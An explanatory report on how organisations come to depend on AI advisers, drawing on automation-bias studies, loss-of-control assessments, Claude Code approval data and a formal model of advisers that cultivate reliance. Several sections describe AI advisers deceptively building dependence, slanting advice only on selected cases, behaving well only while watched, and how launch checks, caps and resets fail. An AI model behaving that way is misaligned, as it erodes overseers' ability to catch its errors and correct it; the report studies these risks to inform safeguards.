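# Institutional dependence on AI advice: how it builds, how it can cost people control, and how to measure and limit it

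## What dependence on AI is, and when it threatens human control

Institutional dependence on AI advice is a lasting state in which an organisation can no longer do a task acceptably without an AI system that recommends decisions. This system, the *adviser*, might score loan applications, rank job candidates or recommend whether to pay a claim. A person, the *reviewer*, then approves, changes or rejects each recommendation. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*.

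Dependence of this kind usually builds up while the advice is mostly right. Checking it takes time, so the organisation gradually checks less and plans its staffing around the system. Whether this matters depends on what people can still do when the advice is wrong, or when somebody wants to switch the system off. Several fields have studied parts of this problem. Engineers and psychologists studied over-reliance on automation long before language models existed, economists have asked who really makes the decisions in a firm, and AI safety researchers discuss "loss of control".

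### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims a week, each with a yes or no. Fifty caseworkers used to decide 20 claims each, and they got 80% right. The office then bought an AI adviser that gets 95% right. Ten reviewers now each handle 100 claims a week, with the adviser's recommendation attached to each claim. In a 40-hour week, the time available for each claim has fallen from two hours to 24 minutes.

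If the reviewers accept everything, this invented office makes 50 mistakes a week instead of the 200 it used to make. How much reviewers could improve on that depends on whether they and the adviser get the same claims wrong. The table assumes their errors are independent, which is a simplification because a hard claim is probably hard for both.

| Claims a week (invented office) | Caseworker alone would be right | Caseworker alone would be wrong | Total |
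|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| Adviser wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

### Reliance, trust and dependence

Reliance means following AI advice, and heavy reliance can be the right policy. In the invented office, a caseworker and the adviser would disagree on 230 claims a week, and the adviser would be right on 190 of them. A reviewer who cannot tell when the adviser is wrong will get the most claims right by always deferring to it. Reviewers who always followed their own judgement would return the office to 80% accuracy.

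Over-reliance means following AI advice when one's own judgement would have been better. If the invented office accepts all the AI's advice, it makes this error on 40 claims a week, though it still does better than under the old way of working. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that was better than one's own judgement, and the office has 190 opportunities to do this each week.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views, which differ over cases like the ten claims that both the adviser and the caseworker would get wrong. The traditional view counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, which gives 50 cases a week in the invented office. A newer view takes into account what the person would have decided alone, so it excludes those ten claims, where the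 advice changed nothing. The least common view is based on how far the technology dominates the person. It includes a category of "beneficial over-reliance", for someone who drops a wrong answer in favour of the system's right one. A reported over-reliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the study used.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and people can rely heavily on a system they don't trust, so a staff survey about trust would not show how much they rely on it. In the think-aloud sessions and interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, apparently because it was easy to reach and they could ask it things anonymously. Interviews are better at explaining this pattern than at showing how common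 it is, but if convenience drives reliance, making a system more accurate or easier to understand may not reduce over-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, whatever they think of it.

Dependence differs from both because it lasts. A caseworker who accepts one bad recommendation in the first week of using an AI adviser has over-relied on it, but could still do the whole job alone. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish single failures of judgement from a settled habit of using the system in place of one's own thinking, and they note that each can arise without the other.

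An institution can depend on AI advice and still make good decisions. Suppose the invented office switches its adviser off on a Monday. Its ten reviewers, working at their old pace, decide 200 claims by Friday and leave 800 waiting, and the same happens the next week. This would happen even if the reviewers had kept all their skill, because there are too few of them. The office clearly depends on its adviser, but with the adviser running it makes 150 fewer mistakes a week than it did before.

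Some dependence does little harm. Calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, but Ibrahim and colleagues grant that this is a smaller worry because calculators are highly reliable, the lost skill is narrow and mistakes usually have minor consequences. They argue that language models are different, partly because the models are not yet reliable across everything people use them for, and partly because the skills at stake, such as critical reasoning, support many others. The first reason weakens as models improve, but the second weakens less because a reviewer needs critical reasoning to spot the remaining mistakes.

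### Formal authority and effective control

Dependence threatens human control when an institution keeps formal authority over an AI system but loses effective control of it. Formal authority is the legal or organisational right to overrule the system or switch it off. Effective control is the practical ability to notice that the system is wrong, overrule it and carry on without it.

Economists described this split well before anyone applied it to AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss who has the right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects. The boss makes an effort to learn about the options, and succeeds with probability *E*. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails, she approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because choosing blind could land her with something much worse. Her expected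 payoff is

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

where *B* is the value to her of her preferred project, *e* is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and *g(E)* is the cost of informing herself. The term *α*, which is at most 1, measures how well their interests match: when the subordinate gets his way, she can expect *α·B*. He has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, and that happens with probability *(1 − E)·e*.

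In this model, rubber-stamping is the best an uninformed boss can do. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgent deadlines shift real authority to subordinates, since both leave the boss less time to get informed. They were writing about people, but the reasoning carries over fairly well to an AI adviser. Each reviewer in the invented office has five times the old caseload. If that leaves time to form an independent view on only one claim in ten, the adviser in practice settles the other nine, even though the office's rules haven't changed. The office loses little as long as the recommendations match what it wants (a high *α*), but reviewers who are rarely informed are also badly placed to notice when the match gets worse.

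*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites reports of far more extreme cases, in which officers approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. The officers mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target. The paper attributes this to speed, lack of access to the underlying data, and workplaces that reward quick approval over verification. These conditions can exist even when a human signs off on every decision.

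The same thing can happen less visibly in ordinary office work. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), company executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter reading an AI-made shortlist and a procurement director looking at a ranked list of suppliers. Both still choose, but the system has already determined what they will look at first and what they will probably never see. Bader argues from business experience rather than measurement, but his examples suggest a weakness in counting overrides, because a recruiter has no recommendation to override when a candidate never reaches the list.

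Law tends to protect people's formal power to overrule AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output. They argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI wears down the skills an overseer needs.

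Control also comes in degrees. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that one must always ask who is in control and at what level. The managers of the invented office may still set its goals and meet them, paying most eligible people on time, while its reviewers have little say over any single claim. The office can also lose one part of effective control and keep the rest. Its reviewers may still notice and correct some mistakes, but the office gave up the ability to carry on without the adviser when it went from 50 caseworkers to ten. On Chin and colleagues' account, disruption can be enough for people to lose control, even if no AI gains it.

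### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control. The active kind is what the term usually brings to mind: a system acts against its operators, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people gradually lose the ability to intervene even though the system has never opposed them. They hand over important decisions, and then oversight lapses because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust the system strongly and nobody requires them to check. At the time, most research had focused on the active kind.

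The next edition kept that emphasis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its section on loss of control covers whether systems have the capabilities to undermine control, whether they tend to use them, and whether people deploy them where they could do harm. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concludes that systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at the level required for loss of control. A footnote limits the section to active loss of control and refers readers to a separate section on human autonomy for over-reliance.

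That other section deals mostly with individuals, covering weaker critical thinking, emotional attachment to chatbots and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself). It mentions institutions briefly, among the evidence gaps. Some researchers argue that poorer decision-making skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such wider effects as highly speculative. Neither section fully covers an organisation like the invented benefits office, because its adviser has done nothing hostile and its problem is bigger than the habits of any one reviewer.

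Other assessments have the same gap. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, covering systems up to mid-2025. They rated loss of control to power-seeking AI "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They left passive loss out of scope, so the rating is not evidence about it either way. The field may be starting to broaden, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions emerging research on "systemic" loss-of-control risks.

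The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition could cause this. A firm that doesn't let AI guide its decisions falls behind rivals that do, so each step of delegation looks sensible on its own, but after enough steps people no longer have the skills to take charge again. This forecast rests on an argument about incentives. The gradual disempowerment argument applies similar reasoning to whole economies and states.

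How quickly people lose control is a separate matter from whether the AI is hostile. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an overview of the literature, distinguishes active from passive loss and, separately, quick takeover from slow accumulation. A system could work against its operators slowly, by giving good advice for years until it became hard to remove.

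Delegation by itself is not a loss of control either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For the invented office, the question is whether it could realistically find 40 competent caseworkers again, and what would happen to claimants in the meantime.

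### Three sources of dependence

The simplest source of dependence is unplanned habit. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not find the way alone. Complacency, the reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, can produce the same result in an office.

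Commercial encouragement is different because a supplier earns more from a customer who uses the product constantly and would find it painful to leave. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them, and other work on how a single confident answer in an agreeable tone removes the friction that independent judgement needs. A company can arrive at such a design without planning to weaken its users, just by giving them what they rate highly.

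The remaining possibility is a system that seeks influence for its own ends. Uuk and colleagues summarise the standard argument that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources and resist interference, because both are useful for almost any goal. For an adviser, people's reliance on it would be such a resource. There is less evidence for this source of dependence than for habit, and much of it comes from artificial tests. Dependence is *cultivated* when the adviser's behaviour or its maker's incentives actively build it up. This does not require a hostile motive. Oberman shows in a formal model that an adviser rewarded only for approval can do best by building reliance.

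The same safeguards do not work against all three. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about AI catastrophes, where misaligned systems, organisational failure and competitive pressure may have different causes and need different protections. It also applies to a single office. To counter habit, the invented office could cut caseloads or run *reliance drills*, which put deliberate mistakes into the advice to see whether reviewers catch them. Neither would change how the supplier makes money. To protect itself from the supplier's incentives, the office would need contract terms that keep it affordable to leave, and measurements that do not come from the supplier. Changing supplier would do little about habit, because reviewers would soon stop checking the new adviser too.

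An influence-seeking adviser would be harder still to handle. It could be right on every routine claim and slant its advice only on the few that served its ends. A drill would not reveal this because it tests only the reviewers, so the office would need to test the adviser itself and limit what it may decide. All three situations look much the same to a reviewer, who sees 100 claims a week with recommendations that are nearly always right. The office therefore cannot tell which situation it is in from the share of recommendations that reviewers accept.

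## Why people check less after a run of good advice

Checking AI advice takes time, and the better the advice is, the less often a check finds a mistake. Checking less after a long run of good recommendations may therefore be sensible. But a clean record is usually weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, and experiments show that people also stop checking for reasons that have little to do with the record.

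### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when

*error rate × loss per error × chance of catching the error > cost of the check*

In the invented benefits office, suppose that a wrong decision costs $10,000 and a check catches half of the adviser's mistakes. Each check costs $20, which is 24 minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. Checking then breaks even when the adviser gets 0.4% of claims wrong. This adviser gets 5% wrong, so the average check prevents $250 of losses, and the reviewers should check every claim.

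The answer could change for a type of claim that the adviser handles much better, such as simple renewals. Reviewers have to infer the error rate on renewals from experience. They can use a statistical shortcut called the "rule of three": after *n* cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 750 clean renewals, the upper limit is 0.4%, which is the break-even rate. A reviewer in the invented office who saw only renewals would reach 750 in under eight weeks, and further checks would then look like a waste of money.

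The same arithmetic makes it expensive to keep people alert. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that as an AI system becomes more reliable, organisations may have more trouble motivating people to oversee it and may have to pay them more. Suppose the invented office paid its reviewers only for the mistakes they caught. To cover the $20 cost of each check, it would have to pay $800 per mistake at a 5% error rate, $10,000 at 0.4% and $100,000 at 0.04%.

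A clean record can be misleading evidence of a low error rate, because it often means only that nobody found a mistake. If each check catches half of the errors, 750 checks that find nothing are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.8%, and the reviewer would need 1,500 such checks to bring that limit down to the break-even rate. If reviewers skim and catch one error in ten, the limit after 750 checks rises to 4%. A reviewer who approves everything unread will have a perfect record however bad the adviser is. Reviewers who stop checking too soon will also find it hard to discover their mistake, because they are no longer doing the checks that would reveal it.

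A clean record is also weaker evidence about unusual cases. If only 30 of the 750 renewals came from people who had recently moved abroad, the record shows only that the error rate for such people is probably below 10%. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the old record is evidence about a system the office no longer uses, even if the reviewers' screens look the same.

The rule of three also assumes that future cases carry the same chance of error as past ones. An adviser that behaves well only while people are watching, or while little is at stake, breaks this assumption, and then no number of clean cases is enough to put a limit on its future error rate.

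### Steady automation and divided attention

Few reviewers work through this calculation, and attention can fade too quickly for the calculation to explain it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. In some cases the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and in others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

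Some of the automation in the constant condition was consistently poor, so the system's steadiness seems to have mattered as well as its quality. An AI adviser whose performance never visibly drops may therefore get less scrutiny than one whose performance varies.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring. They caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this study therefore depended on other tasks competing for attention. The invented office could try taking other duties away from its reviewers. But the sessions were short, so the study can't show whether people would stay alert through months of reviewing claims.

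*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, also linked complacency to doing several tasks at once. It treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to follow wrong recommendations. The review found that experts showed both problems and that simple practice did not overcome complacency. It also found that automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

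The conclusion about instructions may be too pessimistic. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people warned that the AI could make mistakes picked up less of its bias. In one experiment, 93% of the warned group said they had noticed errors, against 81.6% of the others. But the warned group did not estimate a significantly higher error rate (24.4% against 20.5%), and a warning that helps during an experiment may not still help a reviewer after nearly a year on the job. Participants who accepted more of the bad advice also tended to rate it as more helpful, so an office can't judge how good its adviser is by asking reviewers whether they find it useful.

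### Learning from feedback

If people could tell from experience how good an adviser is, checking less after good advice would be fairly safe, because they would check more when the advice got worse. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026).

Participants answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant by text, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the assistant established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with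 the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer.

The first experiment told its 123 participants, all students, the correct answer after each conversation, and the second, with 128 students, did not. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer there. The table shows how often participants switched in the fifth conversation.

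| Experiment | Participants learned the answers? | Assistant previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure of last question) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure of last question) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (sure of last question) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (sure of last question) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

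People relied less on the bad assistant only when they learned the correct answers. When they didn't, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Feedback helped a lot, but 61% of people who were unsure of themselves still followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

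People without feedback could sometimes spot false arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions they felt sure about, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it did not. But resisting one false argument did not make them warier in the last conversation. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one but then followed both equally, so their attitude to a system was again a poor guide to their reliance on it.

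Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to be high from the first conversation and to fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Their fourth experiment compared human advisers with GPT-5, a different model from the one in the earlier experiments. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants, it persuaded 83% of them in the first conversation and 90% after four conversations in which it was right, which was not a significant increase. An exploratory comparison that better matched the share of true arguments found a rise from 74% to 90% for GPT-5, and from 50% to 51% for human advisers. A good record therefore probably increases people's reliance on AI, but much of that reliance is present from the first conversation.

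The setting was artificial. Most participants were psychology students, the researchers picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and few workplace systems are instructed to persuade by any means. The format also mattered. In the third experiment, participants who saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer switched 17% of the time, against 42% for those who had a conversation. People may therefore defer less to a system that only prints "approve" or "reject" than to one that argues for its answer in conversation.

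Still, few workplaces give people feedback as quick and clear as the first experiment did. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback often comes late, is hard to separate from the effects of other causes, or never arrives. In the invented office, a claimant may appeal if the office wrongly refuses a claim, but has little reason to complain if it wrongly pays one. Reviewers would therefore hear about wrongful refusals months later and almost never hear about wrongful payments.

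People also did not learn from feedback why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, people advised by the always-wrong assistant rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although it had been instructed to mislead them.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. In everyday work, users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

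Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. The company's stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People may well read plans more carefully than permission prompts, since a plan covers a whole piece of work and a busy developer can face hundreds of prompts a day. However, users can also reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they catch. Approving a plan may also lead to less checking later. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

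Many users have switched off part of the checking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Almost all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study of whether people catch dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked far more of the same commands.

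The testers may have been careless because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Knowing that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, may have made them more careful. The drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people get used to clicking "approve". But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

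Even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. A long run of harmless prompts can explain only part of those misses, which is consistent with what Jones and colleagues found: people defer heavily from the outset. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures while announcing that automatic approval would become the default, and it says that customers who use automatic approval get more work done. The general pattern agrees with decades of research on automation, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other workplaces.

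### Whether experienced users supervise differently

Experienced Claude Code users give it more autonomy but also interrupt it more often, according to another set of Anthropic data, published in February 2026 and reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so their less frequent use of manual approval may not mean they check less.

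Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the change may be unrelated to trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the default settings required manual approval, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to give the agent as much independence as they preferred.

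The move to automatic approval accounts for the whole rise in interruptions only if people interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the rest. This rough calculation assumes that all sessions have the same number of turns, and that new and experienced users interrupt equally often when they work in the same mode. A gap that large is possible, and Anthropic could test for it by reporting interruptions separately for each mode.

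More interruptions would not necessarily mean better supervision, though. An agent that does not have to wait for approval can do more in a single turn, so a user could interrupt more turns and still look at a smaller share of its actions. Also, only 32% of interruptions gave the agent missing technical context or corrected it, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People also seem to oversee difficult work less. When developers built agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of the agents' actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Long tasks may involve too many steps for anyone to approve each one. But if people were saving their attention for the work where mistakes matter most, we would expect more oversight on complex tasks. The data are consistent with experienced users supervising differently, but they don't show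 that these users catch as many mistakes as before. Testing that would require planting errors, as reliance drills do, and comparing how many new and experienced users catch.

### Whether experts check better

The evidence is mixed on whether using reviewers with more expertise solves the problem. Experts also make mistakes, both by accepting bad advice and by rejecting good advice.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written explanation. People with AI help were 19% more likely than those working alone to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject a proposal. Both groups with AI help also made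 better decisions, so at least some of the extra agreement was worthwhile. The explanations made people comply more but did not improve their decisions.

Only 72 of the 228 participants were experts, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, so the study is weaker evidence about experts than it might seem. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a more recent version of the study that is less favourable to explanations. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not. The explanations discouraged "productive overrides", where a person rejects bad advice, and led people to turn down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The study measured the quality of decisions by agreement with that panel, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

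In a much larger experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals treat a mistake differently when they think it came from AI. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist of which of its five answers were correct. The teachers could use the checklist to work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system, and asked what mark the teacher would give.

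When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from AI rather than a colleague. Their own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark when they thought the source was AI and 1.38 when they thought it was a colleague. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference. Reviewers in a benefits office might similarly let a wrongful refusal stand more readily than a wrongful payment, though nobody has tested this.

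The effect was modest, and teachers in both groups corrected about half of the three-point error. It seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues caution that some of these differences are uncertain. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, scoring −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Each teacher judged only one exercise, so a run of good advice could not have made them less careful. The checklist also made the mistake much easier to spot than it would be in ordinary marking.

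Medical training does not seem to guarantee better checking either. DHInsights reports experiments led by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, in which doctors were no better than laypeople at identifying an AI system's classification errors. In one experiment the treatment had no effect, and the doctors did not notice even when they saw that patients had not recovered. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts over-rely on AI particularly when a task is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

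People can also rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. This is a mistake when both rest partly on the same evidence, such as the same scan, because agreement between them is then weaker confirmation than it seems. Extra information about the patient's circumstances did improve the radiologists' performance.

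Telling expert reviewers to be more sceptical of AI could therefore backfire. It might help the Greek teachers with harsh marks, but radiologists who already give AI too little weight would probably do worse.

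## When an AI adviser gains from being relied on

Dependence that begins as habit might build faster and be harder to notice if the adviser or its maker gains from it. Oberman's formal model (August 2026) shows when an approval-seeking adviser would do better by building reliance than by giving the most helpful answer. It also shows what some common safeguards would achieve. Some evidence suggests that real AI systems face similar incentives, but none of it was gathered in an institution.

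### How reliance grows in the model

The model follows one person and one adviser over many rounds of advice. Its main quantity is the *influence coefficient*, ε, the probability that the person follows the advice in a given round rather than doing what they would have done anyway. It ranges from 0, where the person ignores the adviser, to 1, where the adviser in effect acts through them.

Some proposals would make AI safe by letting it only answer questions. This approach, known as "boxing", relies on people being free to ignore the answers. Oberman objects that this freedom can shrink over a long relationship, so the model lets ε change from round to round:

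ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)·ε(t) + η·(1 − ε(t))

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's latest message builds new reliance. η is zero for a plain, helpful answer and higher for a flattering or especially engaging one. Because 1 − ε is the room left for reliance to grow, each reliance-building message adds a little less than the one before. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, the first such message raises reliance from 0 to 1%, and it takes 69 of them to pass 50%. If reliance also fades by 1% a round, it levels off at 50% however long the adviser continues, because gains and losses cancel out at that point.

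### The choice between answering and cultivating

In each round the adviser can either *answer* as helpfully as possible or *cultivate* reliance. Cultivating makes the message slightly less useful, which immediately costs an amount of approval, c. But it also raises ε, and the model assumes that a more reliant person gives the same answer more approval because they second-guess it less. The strength of this effect is α (unrelated to the α in Aghion and Tirole's model), so the adviser's reward in each round is

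approval for the message itself + α·ε

If reliance doesn't fade, one cultivating message costs c now and adds α·η·(1 − ε) to approval in every later round.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the adviser's patience, γ, which is how much approval in the next round counts relative to approval now. Approval two rounds away counts for γ², and so on, so all the future rounds together count for γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the current one. Starting from no reliance, the first cultivating message pays if α·η·γ/(1 − γ) is greater than c. Allowing for fading and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

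γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An adviser at or below this threshold does best by always answering, while a more patient one does better by cultivating.

Oberman's main example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which gives a threshold of about 0.909. The table applies the model's formulas to three levels of patience, with reliance starting at zero.

| Patience (γ) | Cost of the first cultivating message | Later approval it brings | Rounds spent cultivating | Reliance when cultivating stops |
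|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 |

Oberman proves that, if reliance doesn't fade, the adviser's best plan is to cultivate it in every round until it reaches 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ), and then give only helpful answers. Cultivating eventually stops being worthwhile because reliance has less and less room to grow. At γ = 0.95, somebody who inspected the advice from round 65 onwards would see only the most helpful answers, even though the person being advised now follows the adviser nearly half the time. For reliance that fades, Oberman has only computed particular cases. In some, the adviser cultivates forever, and in others it cultivates again whenever reliance falls too low.

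The numbers are illustrative, and small changes can reverse the result. If reliance faded by 5% a round, or if α were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an adviser with a patience of 0.95 would never cultivate reliance. In the model, approval can create an incentive to build reliance, but somebody would have to measure α, c, η and δ to find out whether a real adviser has that incentive.

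### What a launch check, a cap and a reset achieve

Oberman measures control by how much value the person can still guarantee themselves, whatever the adviser recommends. In each round of the example, the person chooses between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard task, but the adviser pushes the easy one. The value they can guarantee per round is therefore 1 − ε, which falls from 1 at the start to 0.53 when ε reaches 0.47.

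An adviser that always recommended the hard task would leave the person as well off as before, but they still could not guarantee more than 0.53 if its advice changed. The invented benefits office is in a similar position, since it makes good decisions only while its adviser gives good advice.

One possible safeguard is a check at launch that certifies that the adviser starts with little influence and that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message passes the second test automatically, because ε is the probability that the person follows the message. The adviser therefore keeps passing while ε rises. Certifying the starting level doesn't help much either, since later messages change the adviser's influence. Oberman proves that the starting level alone can't usefully limit the loss, because with a patient enough adviser, the person in the example can end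 up able to guarantee almost nothing. If the invented office tested its adviser's influence in the first week, while reviewers still checked every claim, it would learn little about the adviser's influence a year later.

A fixed cap on ε gives a guarantee if something outside the conversation enforces it. In the example, a 10% cap means the person can always secure at least 0.9 per round. The general guarantee is much weaker. Oberman shows that the loss is at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)², but nobody could lose more than 1/(1 − γ) even with no cap. The cap therefore guarantees something only if it is below 1 − γ, which is 5% when γ = 0.95. A cap blocks helpful influence as well as harmful influence, so people who may follow advice only one time in twenty won't get much use from it. The adviser also still has a reason to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

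A memory reset works differently, by making the relationship too short for cultivation to be worthwhile. Suppose that reliance returns to zero after every session and that γ is still 0.95. A cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session gains the adviser 0.097 over the remaining rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 it loses by sending the message. In a 16-round session the gain is 0.102, so this is the shortest session in which cultivating is worthwhile. The harm is tiny at this length, since only one cultivating message is worth sending and it raises reliance by one percentage point. Longer sessions leave room for more cultivation, and the reset doesn't limit how far reliance can rise within a session.

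A bigger problem is that users keep their habits when an AI system's memory is wiped. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance restart above zero, but the reset then leaves that much influence in place. In an organisation, a real reset would have to change how reviewers work, for instance through regular periods without the adviser.

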